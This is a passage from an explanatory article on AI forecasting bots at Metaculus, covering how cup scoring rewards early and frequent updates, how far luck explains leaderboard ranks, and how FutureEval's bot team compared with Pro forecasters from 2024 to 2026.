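Answering every question helps only if the forecasts are better than average. A new entrant starts with zero points, in the middle of the leaderboard, and someone who forecasts badly on every question will fall below people who have forecast on none. But a good forecaster who answers many questions can outrank a more accurate one who answers few. An average of 5 points on 60 questions gives a total of 300, while an average of 20 points on ten questions gives only 200.

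For example, FutureEval, Metaculus's program for measuring AI forecasting (called AI Benchmarking until 2026), had 99 questions in Spring 2026 that both people and bots answered. According to Metaculus, a bot called Preseen-Chestnut had the fifth-highest average score on these questions among the top 20 entrants. It came 15th because it had answered only 71 of them.

A rank also depends on the other competitors. Metaculus's GPT-4o bot came fourth of 55 in a bot-only tournament in the third quarter of 2024. Over the next three quarters it came 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96, although its model and prompt had changed only slightly. Metaculus considers this some evidence that other bots were improving, but warns that ranks are a poor way to track progress because late entrants and early dropouts affect them.

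### Early and frequent updates

Wilson was also cautious about Mantic's result because of the scoring. The cup rewards forecasting early, covering many questions, and updating often, so a bot that is less accurate than its human rivals can still outrank them by reacting to every piece of news.

Suppose a yes/no question is open for 20 days, and a bot and a person both start at 50%. On the eleventh day, news makes a yes 90% likely. Both understand the news equally well, but the bot moves to 90% at once and the person does so five days later. If the answer is yes, the bot gains about 100 × ln(0.9/0.5) × 5/20, or 14.7 points, on the person. If the answer is no, it loses about 40. On average, updating sooner puts the bot 9 points ahead on this question, even though its judgment is no better.

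RAND's Anthony Vassalo accepts that bots have this advantage and wants them for that reason. His biggest problem is getting good forecasts on every topic RAND follows and keeping them current. "I need it to be as good as the crowd," he said of an AI forecaster, adding that it did not have to match the best people. A reliable bot could monitor hundreds of questions, leaving top human forecasters to study the few that deserve closer attention.

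In reply, Vassalo judges forecasters by how useful they would be to an institution that needs broad, up-to-date coverage. A cup total measures that reasonably well, but it is a worse measure of which forecaster would give the better probability on the same question on the same day. Even by Vassalo's standard, Mantic's bot fell a little short in Summer 2025, finishing five places behind the community prediction.

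Rank is also hard to interpret because a bot can improve its forecasts by following the community prediction once it is public. Mantic's early system used outside forecasts, but it is unclear whether they included the community prediction. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises a similar doubt about ForecastBench, a separate test of AI forecasting run by the Forecasting Research Institute, arguing that nobody has established whether the top systems there forecast independently or mostly combine market prices. Good Judgment provides forecasts to decision-makers, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

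### How much is luck?

Wilson called the 60 questions of the Summer 2025 cup a relatively small sample. Even a larger sample can leave a forecaster's average score uncertain. In the Spring 2026 FutureEval results, GreeneiBot2, the best bot on the questions that Pro Forecasters also answered, averaged 20.5 points over 94 questions. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true averages that fit the data, was about 6 points either way.

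Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so with 60 questions instead of 94, GreeneiBot2's margin of error would grow by a factor of √(94/60), or 1.25, to about 7.6 points. The top Pro averaged 25.3, 4.8 points more than the bot. In a contest as short as the cup, that gap would be smaller than the bot's margin of error, and the Pro's score would be uncertain too. Reducing the bot's margin to 4.8 points would take about 150 questions, or two and a half cups.

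The example is only a rough guide because it uses spot scores, while the cup uses time-averaged scores. The bot and the Pro also forecast the same questions, so they shared some of their luck, and comparing their separate margins of error overstates the uncertainty in the difference between their scores.

Still, the margins are large compared with the gaps on a cup leaderboard. A margin of 7.6 points per question is about 450 points over 60 questions. In the Summer 2026 standings on August 20, 128 points separated first place from fifth. If cup scores varied half as much as these spot scores, the margin would still be about 230 points.

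Adding questions makes ranks more reliable, but only slowly. The Spring 2026 bot tournament had 297 scored questions, nearly five times as many as the Summer 2025 cup, and Metaculus still could not clearly separate the top ten bots. Their average scores ranged from 13.2 to 18.9, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide.

Repeated success is better evidence of skill than one high rank. Mantic finished eighth in one cup and in the top four of the next, in Fall 2025. If all 42 regulars in Fall 2025 had been equally good, each would have had about a 10% chance of finishing in the top four. Mantic was in the top ten again in Spring 2026. Luck is unlikely to explain all three results, but Mantic's bot could update quickly in every season, so repeated success doesn't distinguish good judgment from speed.

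### Pros and bots on the same questions

Despite his stake in Preseen, de Neufville considers the bots' recent cup results closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests. FutureEval includes a stricter contest, in which a team of ten Pros and a team of ten bots answer the same questions.

Metaculus chooses the bot team by the bots' scores on the season's other questions, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the questions used to compare the bots with the Pros. It then combines each team's forecasts as it does for the community prediction, but without giving newer forecasts more weight. It hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots, so the bots can't copy them. It scores both teams on the forecasts standing when a question closes, so neither gains from having updated more often.

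The Pros and the bots forecast under different conditions in Spring 2026. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots had only the last hour and a half, so they always had fresh news. A Pro who forecast on the first day and didn't return would have missed anything that happened later.

The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to the outcome that occurred:

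head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. When the Pros say 80% and the bots say 60%, the bots score −29 if the answer is yes and +69 if it is no. Metaculus averages these scores over all the shared questions.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
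|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.6 to 6.1 (calculated from the p-value) |

The bots would average −20 if they gave the right answer a probability of 49% whenever the Pros gave it 60%. They would average −1.25 if they gave it a little over 59%.

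The Pros' lead in Q2 2025, over 93 questions, was far too large to be due to chance. Their lead in Spring 2026, over 99 questions, was not statistically significant. If the teams had been equally good, the Pros would have led by at least that much about a quarter of the time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an even smaller lead, with a p-value of 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would end up at least that far apart in more than nine out of ten such contests.

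Neither result proves the teams are equal. The Summer 2026 interval is wider than the spring one, so a true deficit of five points would still fit the data. The change between the two seasons was too small to count as progress.

The improvement since mid-2025 is much clearer. Little of it comes from Spring 2026 having fewer multiple-choice questions, on which bots had done especially badly. If the bots had kept their Q2 2025 averages for each type of question, they would have scored about −18.7 on the spring mix. They improved on all three types, and on numeric questions they scored +3.47, ahead of the Pros. But the samples for each type are small, with only nine multiple-choice questions in the spring.

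Some of the narrowing may still come from the questions. Scores on individual questions were less than half as spread out in Spring 2026 as in Q2 2025. This would happen if the bots had caught up, but also if the questions had been easier to agree on. The Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the spring questions, but the result was close because many of the bots' wins were larger than the Pros'.

Single bots do worse than small teams of bots. In Spring 2026, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots eventually lowers a team's score. In Summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

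The individual rankings are also more comparable to the cup, where entrants compete alone. In Q2 2025, all ten Pros finished ahead of every bot. In Spring 2026, nine did. By the summer, according to Wilson, Pros held the top four places and six of the top ten. Because the Pros could see each other's forecasts, even their individual scores partly reflect teamwork.

### High ranks in 2025, despite the Pros' lead

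Mantic's bot came eighth in the Summer 2025 cup. In the Q2 2025 contest against the Pros, which overlapped with the cup by about two months, every Pro outscored Mantic's bot, and its team lost by 20 points.

The difference in opponents can reconcile these results even if luck played no part. Bots in the cup competed against several hundred amateurs and about 50 regulars, while those in FutureEval faced ten Pros. If all ten Pros had joined the Summer cup as new entrants and finished ahead of Mantic's bot, it would have dropped only to 18th, still in the top 4% of all entrants. The Pro team is even harder to beat because it combines ten forecasts.

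The cup's rules also favored Mantic more than FutureEval's did. The cup gave Mantic credit for quick updates and let it see the community prediction, while FutureEval compared forecasts at a single moment and hid the Pros' forecasts. Mantic also planned to change models, so the system that came eighth may have been better than the one that lost to the Pros. The published scores don't show how much each factor contributed.

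The same bot repeated this pattern a year later, in Spring 2026, when it finished in the top ten of the cup but came 19th on the 99 questions it shared with the Pros, behind all ten of them. By then the bots as a team had nearly caught up with the Pros, which fits the view in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people and bots were about level in that season's cup.

Mantic's fourth place in Fall 2025 is harder to check. Metaculus ran a bot tournament that season, but it published no comparison of bots with Pros between Q2 2025 and Spring 2026. The bot team went from 20 points behind the Pros to roughly level between those two contests, and the Fall cup took place during that period.
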